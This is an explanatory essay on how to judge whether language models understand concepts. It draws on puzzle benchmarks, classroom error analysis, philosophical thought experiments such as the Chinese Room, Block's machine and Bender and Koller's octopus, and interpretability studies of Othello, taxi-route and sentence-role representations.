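Lawsen asked several models for a program to print the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy from a small number of trials. The models then don't have to write out the long list of moves, but such programs are common in textbooks, so a model could reproduce one from memory. Shojaee and colleagues object to giving models tools for a similar reason, comparing it to letting a student use software in an integration exam.

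*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) found that newer reasoning models still collapsed as puzzles grew, although they often lasted longer on the Tower of Hanoi than on other types. Some failures also look worse than a slip. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), a small model called Qwen3-4B made 22 correct moves with seven disks and then an illegal one. It made further illegal moves and announced at move 63 that all the disks had reached the last peg, although 63 is the number of moves needed for six disks and seven need 127.

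The Tower of Hanoi evidence suggests that the more capable models, at least, fail because they struggle with long answers rather than because they don't know the rules. River Crossing supports the Apple team's view better, because 11 moves are too few for ordinary slips to explain near-total failure. But Claude wrote in one River Crossing attempt that the rule about agents was unclear to it, and the study has no human results for comparison.

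### When failure is strong evidence

Benny's .3 + .4 = .07 is much more convincing evidence that understanding is absent. Erlwanger asked him in person, the sum was short, and Benny could write his answer however he liked. Pupils who understand decimals rarely give that answer, and Benny still gave it after eight weeks of lessons. His answer also followed from a rule he could state.

The particular wrong answer a pupil gives can be much stronger evidence of a faulty rule than the fact that he was wrong. Suppose pupils who understand decimals get this sum wrong 5% of the time, with their mistakes spread evenly over ten answers, so that they write .07 0.5% of the time. A pupil with Benny's rule writes .07 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio in favour of the rule is 0.95/0.05, or 19, if we know only that a pupil was wrong, and 0.95/0.005, or 190, if we know that he wrote .07. The rule also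 predicts his answers to other sums, which a teacher can check.

Removing a demand from a test can mistakenly remove part of the concept being tested. Counting letters in a reordered alphabet and noticing that Mary's ignorance matters are both borderline cases. A judge should decide whether such a step belongs to the concept before seeing which version of the test the system passes.

### Uneven ability

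Many systems pass some fair tests of a concept and fail others. Suppose three systems each judge whether 100 poems are haiku, and each gets 80 right.

| The 20 mistakes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All involve words like "fire", which has one syllable for some speakers and two for others | It has the rule but has trouble counting |
| All are poems with 17 syllables divided wrongly, such as 4-9-4 | It has part of the rule |
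| All are haiku about trains or offices, which it rejects | It may be looking for short poems about nature |

The system with part of the rule seems to partially understand haiku, since it has learned that the number of syllables matters and can apply this to poems it has never seen. We describe pupils this way too. Benny understood halves and quarters even though his decimals were wrong. If understanding comes in degrees, recording only "understands" or "doesn't" would lose useful information.

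The case against partial understanding is that a concept covers indefinitely many cases, and a system that gets a whole class of them wrong has a different concept that overlaps with the right one. People can also use "partial understanding" to excuse any score above zero. For example, someone could say LOOK-UP partially understands falling objects because it has entries for some of the times. On this view, a system that succeeds only on familiar cases doesn't understand the concept at all, however many there are.

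The two descriptions lead to different predictions. If a system has part of a concept, its mistakes should follow from the missing part, and it should succeed on new cases that don't need that part. Explaining the missing part with one example should also improve its answers on other cases that need it. If the system relies on familiarity, its success should depend on how common a case is in its training data, and correcting one answer should do little to improve its other answers. Benny's progress in converting fractions, for example, didn't change how he added decimals.

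A system that has the whole rule can also produce patchy results. Millière and Rathkopf describe networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. One such network had already developed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier still interfered. The network did better on new sums after further training removed those memorised answers.

Claude's results on the Apple puzzles were uneven. It could nearly always complete the 31 moves of the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, but in River Crossing with three pairs it went wrong by about the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few of them in training. To check whether familiarity explains the difference, researchers could describe the Tower of Hanoi as an unfamiliar problem about moving cargo between three docks, with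 the same rules and number of moves. If Claude understood the puzzle's structure, it should do about as well as before. Researchers could also explain one solution to River Crossing with three pairs, then test the model on both three and four pairs. If it had been missing one part of the idea, it should improve on both, but if it only memorised the solution, it should improve only on three pairs.

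## Could a system behave correctly throughout and still not understand?

Suppose Claude solved River Crossing, the puzzle about cargo and every other test researchers could devise. Some philosophers have argued that even a perfect record would not settle whether it understood anything. But their arguments have different targets, and some barely reduce the value of behaviour as evidence.

### The Chinese Room

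In the 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one kind of story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, a program could answer that he didn't, although the story never mentions it. Some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, replied with the thought experiment that philosophers now call the Chinese Room:

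1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room. People outside send in three batches of Chinese writing, which they call a script, a story and questions. To him they are meaningless squiggles.
2. He also has rules, written in English, for matching symbols by their shapes and sending other symbols back. The people outside call these rules the program and his replies the answers.
3. The rules are so good that his answers are as convincing as a native speaker's.
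4. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
5. A computer running the program has nothing that he lacks, so running the program isn't enough for understanding.

Searle claims that a person could follow *any* set of formal rules, not just a bad program, without understanding what the symbols mean. If he is right, EQUATION understands falling objects no better than LOOK-UP does, and reading the program wouldn't help a judge decide whether a system understands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he aims to refute functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever it is made of. His argument therefore threatens many model-based accounts of understanding as much as ability-based ones.

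The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors, so that the entire system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This answer doesn't show that the system fails to understand, because something inside a person can have a property that the person lacks. A man's heart may weigh 300 grams, although he doesn't. A defender of the systems reply can hold that the man now contains two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle objects that the first knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the second knows only which squiggle follows which. That is a fair description of what the man knows about the symbols,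 but the dispute is about whether it also describes the second system. Searle can reply that the only reason to believe the second system understands is that it gives good answers, and he is questioning whether good answers are evidence of understanding. So the systems reply doesn't show that the system understands, either.

The robot reply suggests that the symbols need a connection to the world. A computer in a robot with a camera and arms could see a hamburger and pick it up. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* relates this to causal theories of reference, which say that a word refers to a thing because of causal links between the two. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and still understands nothing. He adds that the reply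 concedes his main point, since it requires more than a program.

A defender can accept that concession and claim that a program *with* the right connections understands. Because this claim is about the robot, Searle's ignorance about the camera matters no more than his ignorance of Chinese did before.

Searle accepted that behaviour can be evidence of mental states. If a robot behaved like a person over a wide range of situations, he wrote, we would find it "rational and indeed irresistible" to attribute mental states to it, as long as we knew nothing more about it. We would stop once we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. When critics asked how we know that other people understand, if not by their behaviour, he replied that he was asking what we attribute to them, not how we know they have it. In terms of the fever example, he distinguishes the fever from the thermometer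 reading. He also thinks that discovering a program is like discovering that the thermometer is broken, but this depends on his disputed claim about programs.

### A neural network made of goats

Searle also imagined a man opening and closing valves in a huge set of water pipes, arranged like the connections in a Chinese speaker's brain. He thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together might understand Chinese. *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II* (de Wynter, 2026) makes a similar argument with goats instead of pipes. It describes a small neural network that de Wynter built and trained inside a medieval strategy game. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft researcher builds a working neural network out of goats*, a goat on grass represents 0, a goat on a bridge represents 1, and the game's scripting tools turn these goats into logic gates.

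According to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism*, De Wynter warns that researchers who ascribe human-like attributes to language models could be wrong, because the same reasoning might extend to anything built in a sufficiently powerful medium, such as LEGO or the Greater Boston Area. He does not argue for or against the models having such attributes.

This adds little to the water pipes as an argument about understanding. A functionalist can accept the conditional claim in the title. If a language model understands haiku, then an enormous herd of goats running the same model would too, although no single goat would. De Wynter's network is far too simple to talk about haiku, so it can't show whether the idea that a herd understands would still seem absurd after an hour's conversation with the herd.

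De Wynter's complaint about research methods is more useful. IBM (2026) reports that he reviewed hundreds of papers and found that 57% assumed from the start that language models have human-like traits. Of the papers that set out to study these traits, 77% concluded that they exist. That figure could mean that the traits are common, or that the methods would detect them in anything. To find out which, researchers need to apply the same methods to something that clearly lacks the trait. If a study's definition of "cooperation" also covers goats passing a signal along a row of bridges, meeting that definition is poor evidence that a language model cooperates in any richer sense.

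### Block's look-up machine

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) uses a different thought experiment to attack a behavioural definition of intelligence, which identifies it with the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types. This definition is harder to refute than similar definitions of other mental states. An actor can pretend to be in pain without feeling any, so pain can't just be pain behaviour. But it seems that only something intelligent could pretend perfectly to be intelligent.

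Block's machine is meant to behave correctly throughout without understanding. Its programmers list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's remarks are all sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that start with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it searches for conversations that start with the three sentences typed so far, and so on. Block thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it has a sensible reply to everything.

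The programmers did all the thinking before the conversation began. Block compares the machine to Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each one's moves against the other, so he seems brilliant only to people who don't know his method.

Someone who accepts the systems reply can still agree with Block, who claims only that some ways of producing the right answers, such as looking them all up, don't count. He doesn't claim that every program lacks understanding, or that a machine must think as people do. He would accept Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours.

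A defender of the behavioural definition could object that the machine runs out of answers after an hour. Block replies that the programmers could prepare it for a test of any fixed length, and that people can't talk forever either. The defender might then say that people could go on indefinitely if they had unlimited memory and never got bored or died. Block grants that this is probably true of us and false of the machine. But that claim separates the mechanism that handles language from memory and motivation, so a definition that relies on it is no longer purely about behaviour. Ability theorists who already distinguish competence from performance can accept this more easily than the behaviourists Block was criticising.

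### The size of the machine

Suppose the judge can choose from only ten sensible remarks at each turn, and the machine stores one reply to each. There are 10 possible conversations after one turn, 100 after two and 10¹⁰⁰⁰ after 1,000. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if each atom could store a whole conversation, we would need about 10⁹²⁰ universes. Ten remarks is a very low estimate. Block considers 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences for each of the 100 sentences in an hour's conversation, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations.

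Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. The definition is a claim about what intelligence *is*, so one conceivable case of sensible responses without intelligence refutes it. He also mentions ways to make the machine smaller, such as limiting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English, but admits that they only delay the explosion in size.

Block points out that changing the definition to exclude machines that need such enormous tables would concede his argument, because whether a system counted as intelligent would then depend partly on how it produced its answers.

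The size of the machine does matter, however, to someone judging whether a system understands. In the earlier calculation, reserving a 5% probability for an unknown rival that always passed kept the probability of understanding below 91%, no matter how many tests the system took. A complete table is that kind of rival, but nobody can build one, so we don't have to reserve any probability for it.

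A lookup table small enough to build could cover every possible conversation only if the conversations were short. If the judge has ten possible remarks at each turn, a table of 10¹⁵ stored conversations could cover all the possibilities for only 15 turns. If the judge chose among those remarks at random for 20 turns, the chance that the table contained the whole conversation would be at most one in 100,000. A long, unpredictable conversation can therefore be very strong evidence that a system is not just looking up stored replies.

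This doesn't rescue the definition, because even a thermometer that was never wrong would only be evidence of a fever.

Most shortcuts take up much less space than a table. ELIZA replied to an enormous range of messages using a small number of keywords, and Benny's rule gave an answer to every decimal sum. The calculation shows that a system that does well on long, varied tests must use a fairly general method, but that method could still be the wrong one.

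### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke developed this last problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), building on passages like the one about the pupil who continues "+2" with 1004. He invented a rule called "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. All her past answers fit both addition and quus. Asked for 68 + 57, she says 125. A sceptic replies that she has always meant quus by "plus", so she should have said 5. What fact about her shows that the sceptic is wrong?

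Testing her on 68 + 57 rules out this version of quus, but however many sums she gets right, infinitely many other rules match addition on all of them and differ on the next.

The sceptic's challenge applies to people because it covers what they can find in their own minds as well as what an outsider can observe. Kripke lets the woman search her own mind. She might remember learning to add by counting two heaps of marbles together, but the sceptic can ask whether by "count" she meant "quount", which gives 5 whenever one of the heaps has 57 or more. She might say that she has always been disposed to answer 125. Kripke objects that she has no such disposition for numbers too long to add in a lifetime, and that her dispositions include her mistakes. If she tends to forget to carry, she is disposed to give some wrong answers, yet we would still say that she means addition. So the argument is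 no reason to be stricter with machines, because if it shows that a language model has no definite concept of addition, it shows the same about the examiner.

On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein accepts that no fact about the woman alone answers the sceptic. We say that she means addition because her answers agree with other people's often enough. Many philosophers reject this, but a judge doesn't need to settle it. Once we assume that a system uses *some* rule, we can ask which rules are likely. The 5-8-5 haiku is much more plausible than quus. Quus is very unlikely in a person, because teachers don't meet pupils who add that way and nothing in ordinary lessons would explain the exception at 57.

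It is harder to say which odd rules a neural network is likely to learn. If developers trained one only on sums with up to three digits, its training would not have penalised a rule that broke down at four. Such a rule is a fairly plausible kind of quus. A judge who knows something about the training can look for such boundaries and test beyond them.

### The octopus

Searle allowed that a system might manipulate symbols perfectly, but Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on the form of language, such as written text, would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Tests could therefore, in principle, count against their claim. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, and understanding as working out that intention. They argue that because intentions are about things outside language,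 nobody can learn this relation from text alone, however much there is.

In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes good at predicting B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and pretends to be B.

The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often answered similar messages that way. A is satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what sticks or bears are, so it can't help. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar emergency, and its answer, "You're not going to get away with this!",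 was no help either.

GPT-2 is long obsolete, and newer models can handle some problems of this type. Keyon Vafa, who worked on the potemkin study, gives an example in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*. Language models answer correctly when asked in what order to stack a marble, an inflatable beach ball, a stove pot and some grass, although that question was presumably not in their training data.

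Such successes don't directly refute Bender and Koller, since many models now learn from more than plain text, including ratings from people and, in some cases, images. Bender and Koller accept that extra information can provide some grounding. They even allow that a learner might pick up some of what computer code means if it can interpret the accompanying tests, which pair inputs with outputs. For the same reason, though, their argument doesn't show that today's models lack meaning.

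Their prediction also risks becoming impossible to test. They consider programs that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without any translated examples. If these programs became as accurate as programs trained on human translations, they write, their argument would imply that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That may be true, but if they said the same about every task that a text-trained system mastered, no test would ever count as sensitive enough to prove their prediction wrong.

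Researchers have been divided over whether a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the researchers in language technology agreed that it could.

One reply is that a speaker's words can refer to things the speaker has had no contact with. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might appear. Ants might trace it in the sand by accident, or a student called Luke might text it to a friend after reading it in a short article. The sentence is false, since Gödel proved this, and it is all Luke has ever read about Peano. Luke has still said something false about Peano, while the ants have said nothing, because Luke got the name from a community of speakers whose use of it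 goes back to Peano himself. A language model's training text has the same history, so its words may refer to Peano too.

Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to the speech community in the relevant sense, and whether it can intend, even implicitly, to use words as others do. On the second question, *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that Luke can intend to refer to Peano while knowing nothing about him, so his success doesn't show that reference is possible without an intention. Mandelkern and Linzen warn against demanding more of models than we do of young children, who refer to things without any clear idea of a speech community.

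Even if the model's words refer, this gives it very little understanding. Luke refers to Peano without knowing anything true about his work. Similarly, a model's use of "Pareto optimal" could have the right history even if the model always misapplied the term.

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reply more directly to the question of understanding. They argue that a concept's meaning comes largely from its *conceptual role*, the way it relates to other concepts. We can imagine postage stamps that are made of glass, larger than a house or only online, and still recognise them as stamps because people pay for them to have letters delivered. Many of these relations between concepts are available in text, because people who had the concepts wrote it. On this view, the octopus has part of the concept "coconut" but not the part about what coconuts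 look like, much as people once understood water without knowing that it was H₂O.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that conceptual-role theories traditionally require more than learning which words tend to occur together. They also require sensitivity to inferences and to how concepts combine. Someone who has the concept "stamp" should expect trouble if someone posts a letter without one, and be able to work out what a forged stamp is. Tests of consistent use can check for this. But Piantadosi and Hill locate conceptual role in the relations between a system's internal states. They conclude that we can't tell what a model means from its design or training data, and have to examine how those states relate to one another.

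## What do a model's internal workings add to its behaviour as evidence?

Researchers can look for these relations directly, because they can record every number a neural network computes. They can also change those numbers while the network runs. Researchers outside the developer can do this only with models whose weights are public, so most of the evidence comes from models smaller than the leading commercial ones.

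### Behaviour, readable information and used information

Suppose the imaginary machine that accepts any three lines with 17 syllables in total as a haiku is a neural network that first counts the syllables in each line. Researchers could collect three grades of evidence about it.

| Grade of evidence | What researchers do | What they find |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Ask about 5-7-5 and 5-8-5 poems | It accepts the first kind and rejects the second |
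| Readable information | Try to recover the syllable count of each line from the network's activity | They can tell 5-7-5 from 4-9-4 |
| Used information | Change the activity for a 5-7-5 poem so that it reads as 4-9-4 | The network still accepts the poem |

Changing the counts shows that the way the syllables are divided makes no difference to the network's answer. The network looks as if it has the concept because the counts that can be read from it record this division.

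In this case, showing the network a 4-9-4 poem would have been easier than looking inside it. Looking inside helps more when nobody has thought of the right poem, or when no input would produce the state researchers want to test.

### How a probe works

As a network processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a vector, for every word or word fragment. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from these vectors. Without changing the network, they run it on many inputs for which they know the answer, record the vectors, and adjust the probe until it predicts the answer from them. They then test the probe on new inputs.

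A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. With weights of 2 and −1, for example, the activity (3, 1) gives 5 and the activity (1, 4) gives −2, so the probe could output "yes" for positive totals and "no" for negative ones.

A successful probe shows that the activity contains the information, but the network may ignore it, as the haiku network ignores how the syllables are divided. The probe may also have learned to count the syllables itself, since the early layers of a network still carry the words of the poem and a powerful enough probe could count from those. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes, and often train the same probe on a network with random weights. If the probe does just as well on the random network, its success is not evidence of what the original network learned.

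### The Othello network

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. A legal move traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of moves. The lists contained no picture of the board, no rules and no record of which discs had changed colour. After training, the model nearly always proposed legal moves.

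To find out whether the Othello network was keeping track of the board, researchers trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. More complex probes read the board accurately, but linear ones did poorly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes also worked if they were trained to distinguish the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's. The network predicts moves for both sides in turn, so "mine" and "yours" are more convenient categories than "black" and "white". To get from "mine" to "black", a probe also has to take account of whose turn it is, and a single weighted sum can't combine the two facts correctly. A failed probe may therefore mean only that researchers looked for the information in the wrong form.

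Both teams then altered the activity. Suppose a row contains one of the player's discs, then two of the opponent's, then an empty square. Playing on the empty square is legal because it traps the two discs. If researchers change the activity so that the probe reads the first disc as the opponent's too, the move no longer traps anything in that row. A network that uses the board should then stop predicting the move, unless another line of discs makes it legal. The network's predictions did change to match the altered boards, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* takes this to confirm that the internal board helps cause its moves.

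Wu (2026) points out in *Map Users and Mapmakers* that some of the altered boards could never arise in ordinary play. A network that had only memorised how games continue would have had nothing to recall for these boards, so this result is much stronger evidence than the probes alone. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) gives another reason not to rely on probes. A linear probe could read the board even from a network with only one layer, so some of the information may be quite easy to extract from a list of moves.

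The finding extends beyond one small network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports more direct evidence that models trained on the game learn the layout of the board. It covers seven kinds of model, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5.

### The taxi network

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) got a very different result in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, where they trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks nearly always proposed legal turns, and a probe could usually read the taxi's current position from their activity. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from a network's routes contained streets that don't exist, some of them physically impossible. The networks also became much less reliable when they had to take detours.

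A network can give good directions even if its map is incoherent. In an invented example, two routes bring a taxi to the same corner, facing the same way, where it can turn left or go straight on. A network with a coherent map should allow the same moves whichever route the taxi took. This network allows only those two moves after the first route, but after the second it also allows a right turn through an office building. Its top-ranked move may be "straight on" both times, so a test that checks only that move would miss the error.

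This check uses only behaviour, and it exposed a fault that the probe had missed. The probe could show that the network usually encoded the taxi's location, but not that it consistently represented how the places were connected. Researchers can apply the same check to Othello, since different orders of moves can lead to the same board. Changing a few squares on the network's internal board shows that this board affects the next move, but not that the network treats every sequence of moves leading to the same board alike.

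### Plausible and impossible events

The Othello network learned one small world with exact rules. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether ordinary language models represent a less clear-cut distinction, between what is unlikely and what can't happen. They used matched sets of sentences. In one set, someone chills a drink using ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or yesterday (inconceivable).

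For each pair of categories, the researchers took many pairs of sentences, one from each category, and measured the network's activity at the final full stop. They subtracted the activity for one sentence from the activity for its partner, then averaged the differences to get a direction in the network's activity. They then checked which of two new sentences lay further along that direction. Brown University's *Do AI language models 'understand' the real world?* (2026) reports that this method distinguished improbable from impossible events with roughly 85% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

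The directions worked on quite different material. Lepori and colleagues had found them using violations of physics, such as baking a cake inside a freezer, and then tested them on violations of biology, such as being born with wings. Other pairs used the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Of the eleven models, the five with at least two billion weights did clearly better than the smaller ones.

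The internal measure also matched people's uncertainty. Both estimates in the next table come from the model Gemma 2 9B, after the researchers fitted them to people's answers about other events.

| Someone is about to... | People who called it possible | Estimate from internal activity | Estimate from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
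| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The probability a model gives to a sentence is a poor guide here because it depends on many things besides whether the event could happen. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues found that models sometimes gave a higher probability to a sentence about a brake issuing a parking ticket than to one about an event that was merely unlikely. The internal evidence makes it unsafe to conclude from these probabilities alone that the models couldn't tell the impossible from the unlikely. But sentence probability is only one kind of behaviour, and a fairer comparison would also ask the models directly whether each event is possible.

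It is less clear whether the models use these directions. Lepori and colleagues tested this with 30 sentence openings and two small models, pushing each model's internal activity along a direction while it wrote the next few words. Gemma 2 2B normally completed "Someone fed the child with a" with words like "spoon". After a push towards the impossible, it wrote "new song". Other attempts failed. For example, Llama 3.2 3B still had someone hit a ball with a "bat" after a push towards the inconceivable.

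On average, the model's completions became more surprising as Lepori and colleagues pushed it towards the improbable, the impossible and then the inconceivable. They call this evidence preliminary, and they compared these completions only with ones written without any push. A large push in an arbitrary direction might also produce strange text. They would need to try pushes of the same size in random directions to rule that out.

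### Moving a word to another role

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) made more precise changes to find out how a network records who did what to whom. If it only added the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs", then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would give the same total.

Their proposal is that the network combines each word with its role before adding. In the simplest version, A is 1, B is 2 and C is 3, and each letter's position decides which slot its number goes in. "CA" then becomes (3, 1) and "AC" becomes (1, 3). The general formula is

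sentence vector = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

where each f is the vector for a word and each r is the vector for its role. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, and W and b convert the total into the network's own format.

To test the proposal, the researchers fitted the formula to a network's activity, replaced the network's vectors with the formula's, and checked whether the network still gave the right answers. In small networks trained to reverse lists of letters, it did so at least 99.98% of the time when the roles were positions counted from both ends. A version of the formula that ignored position did badly on these networks but worked well on networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter, so the method doesn't find structure in everything. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared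 Structure Across Linear Directions* finds the same kind of structure in an Othello network, which combines a vector for each square with one for its colour.

McCoy and colleagues then studied seven language models. They trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from a model's activity at the full stop, and the network usually still succeeded when given the formula's vectors instead. As they acknowledge, this doesn't show that the language models themselves use the information. So they replaced the vectors inside one model, GPT-OSS-20b, with the formula's and had it complete six kinds of task, including sums, syllogisms and turning sentences into the passive. According to The Insider, a Russian news site, the largest drop in accuracy was 2.36%, on the sums.

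The formula also lets researchers move a word. Starting from "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they remove "clever" from the role of describing the subject and add it back in the role of describing the object. The model should then behave as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The Insider reports that such changes worked 90% of the time on average.

This is good evidence that GPT-OSS uses a record of which word belongs where, and that its success on these tasks doesn't come only from which words are present. It doesn't show that the model knows what a doctor is, or what helping involves. The roles may not be grammatical either, since in the experiments on full stops, a word's position in the sentence described the model's activity better than its grammatical role did. A system that confused the two would have trouble with "the lawyer was helped by the doctor", where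 the person who helps comes last.

### When internal measures and answers disagree

Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026), in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, seem at first to contradict this. They wrote 108 sentences in six groups, and the sentences within each group used much the same words. One group included "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment". Thirty people read the sentences in a brain scanner, and 502 others rated how similar pairs of sentences were in meaning.

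The researchers also used several computer models to measure how similar each pair was, by comparing the models' vectors for whole sentences. The table covers the 918 pairs from the same group, for which shared words are little help.

| Source of the similarity scores | Correlation with people's ratings | Correlation with brain activity |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors, ignoring order | 0.437 | −0.204 |
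| Language models' sentence vectors | 0.661 | −0.045 |
| Hybrid with a separate vector for each role | 0.683 | 0.070 |

The language models' vectors made sentences with swapped roles look more alike than people judged them to be. But when the researchers asked GPT-4 to rate the same pairs directly, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, the highest of any method. The vectors came from other models, since GPT-4's internal activity isn't public, so the difference between the vectors and the ratings doesn't show that one system was inconsistent. The hybrid also relied on GPT-4 to identify the roles.

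Fodor and colleagues stress that they haven't shown that language models fail to represent roles. A small example explains how a network can record roles clearly and still score badly on similarity. Suppose "cats chase dogs" has the vector (3, 1) and "dogs chase cats" has (3, −1), where the first number reflects the words and the second their order. The usual measure of similarity, which runs from −1 to 1, divides the product of the vectors by their lengths:

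(3 × 3 + 1 × (−1)) / (√10 × √10) = 8/10 = 0.8

The sentences look very similar, but a probe that checks whether the second number is positive can distinguish them every time. McCoy and colleagues looked for the part of the activity that encodes order, while Fodor and colleagues measured all the activity at once.

The brain results are harder to interpret as evidence about understanding, because people's own ratings of meaning had almost no correlation with the brain activity. If matching the scans were a test of whether a system understands who did what, people's considered judgements would fail it too.

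### Beckmann and Queloz's kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz, in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), use findings like these to distinguish several kinds of understanding. *Conceptual* understanding means having an internal feature that responds to the same thing in its many forms. *State-of-the-world* understanding means keeping track of changing facts, as the Othello network does with its board. *Principled* understanding means having a general procedure that connects many separate facts. They call this last kind *crystallised* if the model learned the principle in training, and *fluid* if it can work out a new one while answering.

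In September 2026, Wu reassessed what such evidence supports. Wu accepts that the internal representations have real content and affect behaviour, and asks how much more a judge can conclude from them.

| Kind of understanding | Evidence | What Wu accepts | What Wu leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responds to several languages and to pictures, and strengthening it changes the model's output | The model recognises the bridge in those forms | Whether it could learn to recognise something unfamiliar |
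| State-of-the-world | The Othello network's altered boards | The network uses the board to predict moves | Whether it could learn another game's rules from examples |
| Principled, crystallised | A network's method for modular addition | It can calculate sums it has never seen | Whether it could work out a different operation from a few examples |
| Principled, fluid | Systems that solve ARC puzzles by proposing programs and checking them against the examples | The whole system can find a rule from examples | Whether it could choose what to observe, or keep the rule for later |

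Wu supports the distinction with two imaginary systems. Both have the same accurate map of six places and the same method of finding routes, so they answer every question about the map correctly. Each then receives reports on which of the 15 possible connections exist among six other places. One draws a new map and the other keeps its old one. A judge who asked only about the original map could not have known which system would learn, however difficult the questions were.

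This limits claims about a general ability to learn concepts more than claims about a particular concept. Most people who understand haiku learned the rule from someone else, and we say they understand it without asking them to discover another verse form from examples. Wu agrees that people understand many ideas they couldn't have discovered themselves, and doesn't make such discovery a condition of having a concept. The distinction matters most when someone describes the Othello network as having "a world model" and a reader takes this to mean it could learn about other worlds too.

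Wu also explains how internal evidence can justify confidence about untested cases. Suppose we know that a system holds an accurate map and searches outwards from the starting point, one connection at a time. We can then prove that it will find the shortest route between any two places on the map, even for pairs we have never tested. Similarly, someone who has read the formula in EQUATION knows what it will return for 2.5 seconds without running it.

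The network for modular addition comes closest to this ideal. It adds numbers on a clock face with 113 positions, which gives 12,769 possible sums. Researchers trained it on 30% of them, found that it uses a general method based on Fourier analysis, and tested this finding by disabling parts of the network. With so few possible sums, they could also check every answer without looking inside the network. Nobody has a comparable account of how a large language model uses a concept like "Pareto optimal". Such an account would be most useful for concepts like this, whose cases can't all be listed.

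### What internal evidence can exclude

Inspecting a system's internal workings could immediately reveal that it only looks up its answers, like Block's machine. It can also rule out particular shortcuts, as the altered Othello boards rule out memorised games. And it can rebut the claim that a system lacks some distinction altogether. The models that failed to give sensible probabilities in the brakes and clouds examples did, internally, separate the impossible from the unlikely.

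Ruling out a second mechanism alongside the one researchers have found is much harder. A network that uses its internal board most of the time might still rely on memorised openings. This happened in the modular addition network, which had a general method but still gave some memorised answers. If moving a word works 90% of the time, something else may be affecting the model's behaviour in the other cases, or the researchers' formula may be slightly wrong.

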